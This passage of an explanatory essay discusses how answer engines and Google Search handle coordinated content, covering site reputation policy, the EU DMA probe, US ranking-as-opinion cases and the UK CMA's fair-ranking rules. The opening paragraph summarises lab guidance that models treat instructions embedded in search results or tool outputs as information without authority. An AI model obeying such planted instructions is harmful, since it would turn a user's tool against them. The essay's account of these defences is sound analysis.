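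Labs' guidance to their models only partly addresses coordinated content. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to show "appropriate skepticism" towards low-quality or unreliable websites, and to treat instructions in search results as information, not orders. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, instructions in web pages and other tool outputs have "no authority" by default. These rules help against hidden instructions, but less against ten coordinated review sites that each look reliable.

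OpenAI also asks its models to explain how much support each view on a contested topic has. The advice is sensible, but it gives campaigners a reason to fake support. A model can follow the advice well only if it has some idea which supporters are independent.

### Google's dispute with European publishers

The same conflict over detection, penalties and appeals has already arisen in ordinary search, over Google's site reputation policy. Google gives a page some credit for the overall quality of its site, so the same page ranks higher on a respected site than on an unknown one. In its submission to the British authority, Google describes two competing grocery sites, A and B. Site B arranges for C, an unrelated site with a better reputation, to host its content. The hosted pages then outrank A's, and searchers may see B's content twice, once on B and once on C.

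Google banned this practice in March 2024, after more than 1,000 user complaints. It most often involved news publishers hosting coupon pages for outside companies. Google quotes a co-founder of one such company, who said the company helped publishers generate "passive income" from the authority their sites already had.

Publishers and the European Commission saw the policy differently. In November 2025, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on dominant online platforms. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission thought the policy affected a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. A spokesperson quoted in Euronews' *Brussels to probe Google for allegedly demoting news in search results* (2025) said media companies had lost revenue and visibility. A violation could have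 cost Google's parent company up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue.

Google argued that publishers could still host such pages and promote them to their own readers, but had no right to income from selling rank. It added that German courts had dismissed nearly identical claims, and that the policy was "not a judgement about the quality or desirability" of the hosted content. That last claim is a little hard to accept under Google's current guidance, because reviewers compare the quality of the hosted pages with that of the rest of the site. They use this comparison as evidence of whether the host controls the content, but a publisher with a rough new section might still worry.

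Google partly gave way in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), which announced that from 30 August its penalties under the policy would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. In the EEA, Google may instead separate the hosted section from the main site in its systems, so that over time each ranks on its own merits. Google gives the example of casino pages on a medical site, which would then compete with other casino pages. The penalties remain outside the EEA, so the same page can rank differently depending on where the searcher is, as The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* points out.

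Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers". The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement. Critics thought the repeal would hurt users. The think tank ITIF argued in *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) that low-quality pages could now benefit more easily from a reputable site's rank. ITIF published this four days after the change took effect, before anyone could have measured the results.

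In principle, ranking a section separately from its main site seems better than penalizing it, because its pages lose the benefit of the main site's reputation but keep whatever rank they would earn alone. Google said it wanted that result. But separation isn't automatic, and Google says a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals. European users may therefore keep seeing some pages that rank higher because of the main site's reputation for a while, as ITIF fears.

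The policy also shows how a company can let sites challenge its decisions without publishing the signals it uses. Google notifies the sites it acts against, and they can ask for reconsideration. Eligible sites can then take the dispute to mediation. For sites in the EEA, Google promises quick answers and more detailed reasons.

Google's examples also help publishers. Google would probably accept a coupon section that a publisher runs with an outside partner if the publisher takes editorial responsibility for it, discloses that it is commercial, and lets readers report codes that don't work.

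### American courts and ranking as opinion

American courts have given search companies much more freedom. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), Search King sued after Google lowered its PageRank. The company had been selling advertising on other people's sites at prices that depended partly on those sites' PageRank. A federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the case, reasoning that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's importance, which nobody can prove true or false, and that the First Amendment protects it even if Google lowered the score deliberately.

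*e-ventures Worldwide v. Google* raised the problem of motive more directly. Google had removed more than 200 of the company's websites from its results as "pure spam". The company claimed that Google's real motive was to protect its advertising income, since businesses that rank well through SEO have less need to buy ads. A federal court in Florida let part of the case proceed in 2016, but in 2017 it ruled for Google, comparing ranking and removal to a newspaper editor's decisions about what to print.

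Both decisions came from trial courts, which don't bind other courts, and both concerned lists of links. An answer engine that discounts a campaign when it chooses sources is doing something similar and could make the same argument. It is less clear how far the argument extends to the text of an answer. A company that wrote "these reviews appear to be fake" would be making a factual claim about the reviewers, who might sue for defamation if it were false.

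The comparison with newspapers protects biased engines as much as those that fight spam. If a ranking is only an opinion, a publisher can't win by showing that the engine made a mistake.

### Britain's fair-ranking rules

Britain has tried to limit that freedom without making spam harder to fight. In June 2026, the CMA decided in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) to require Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The rules cover AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as ordinary results. According to the CMA's short guide for businesses, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply.

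The rules directly address companies that judge content in which they have a stake. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has other contracts with it, or has exercised legal rights against it. It must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent services from other companies, with a limited exception while it tests new features. Some businesses wanted the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA thought the ordinary meaning was clear enough. That leaves a lot of room to argue about whether a score for coordinated content is objective.

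In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to announce the purpose of a significant change to its ranking criteria, but not the indirect signals behind the scores. Google also doesn't have to reveal anything about such a change that could help people manipulate results.

Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of a change if publishers can act to avoid or reduce its effect on their ranking. The CMA gives the introduction of the site reputation policy as an example, so a new policy against hidden networks of review sites would probably need the same notice. That would give honest publishers six weeks to fix mistakes, but it would also give the networks time to adapt.

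Publishers can ask Google to reconsider a manual action, which is a penalty imposed by its staff, and the CMA expects a proper reply within 14 business days. Publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index also get a way to settle disputes. If at least 50 publishers send feedback on a significant change within 30 business days, Google has to report it to the CMA. The CMA counts separate brands and sites as different publishers here, even if one company owns them all. A large media group could therefore supply many of the 50, which is the same kind of overcounting that answer engines are supposed to avoid. This does little harm because reaching the threshold only triggers a report.

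The rules apply to Google's search services and not to ChatGPT or Perplexity. Even there, a publisher can ask for reconsideration of a manual action but not of an automatic reduction in its weight. It can give feedback on a significant change to ranking, but the authority does not intend that process for complaints solely about one publisher's rank relative to another's. If a model in AI Mode treats a small antivirus reviewer as a likely part of a campaign while writing an answer, the reviewer will get no notice and have no decision to appeal.
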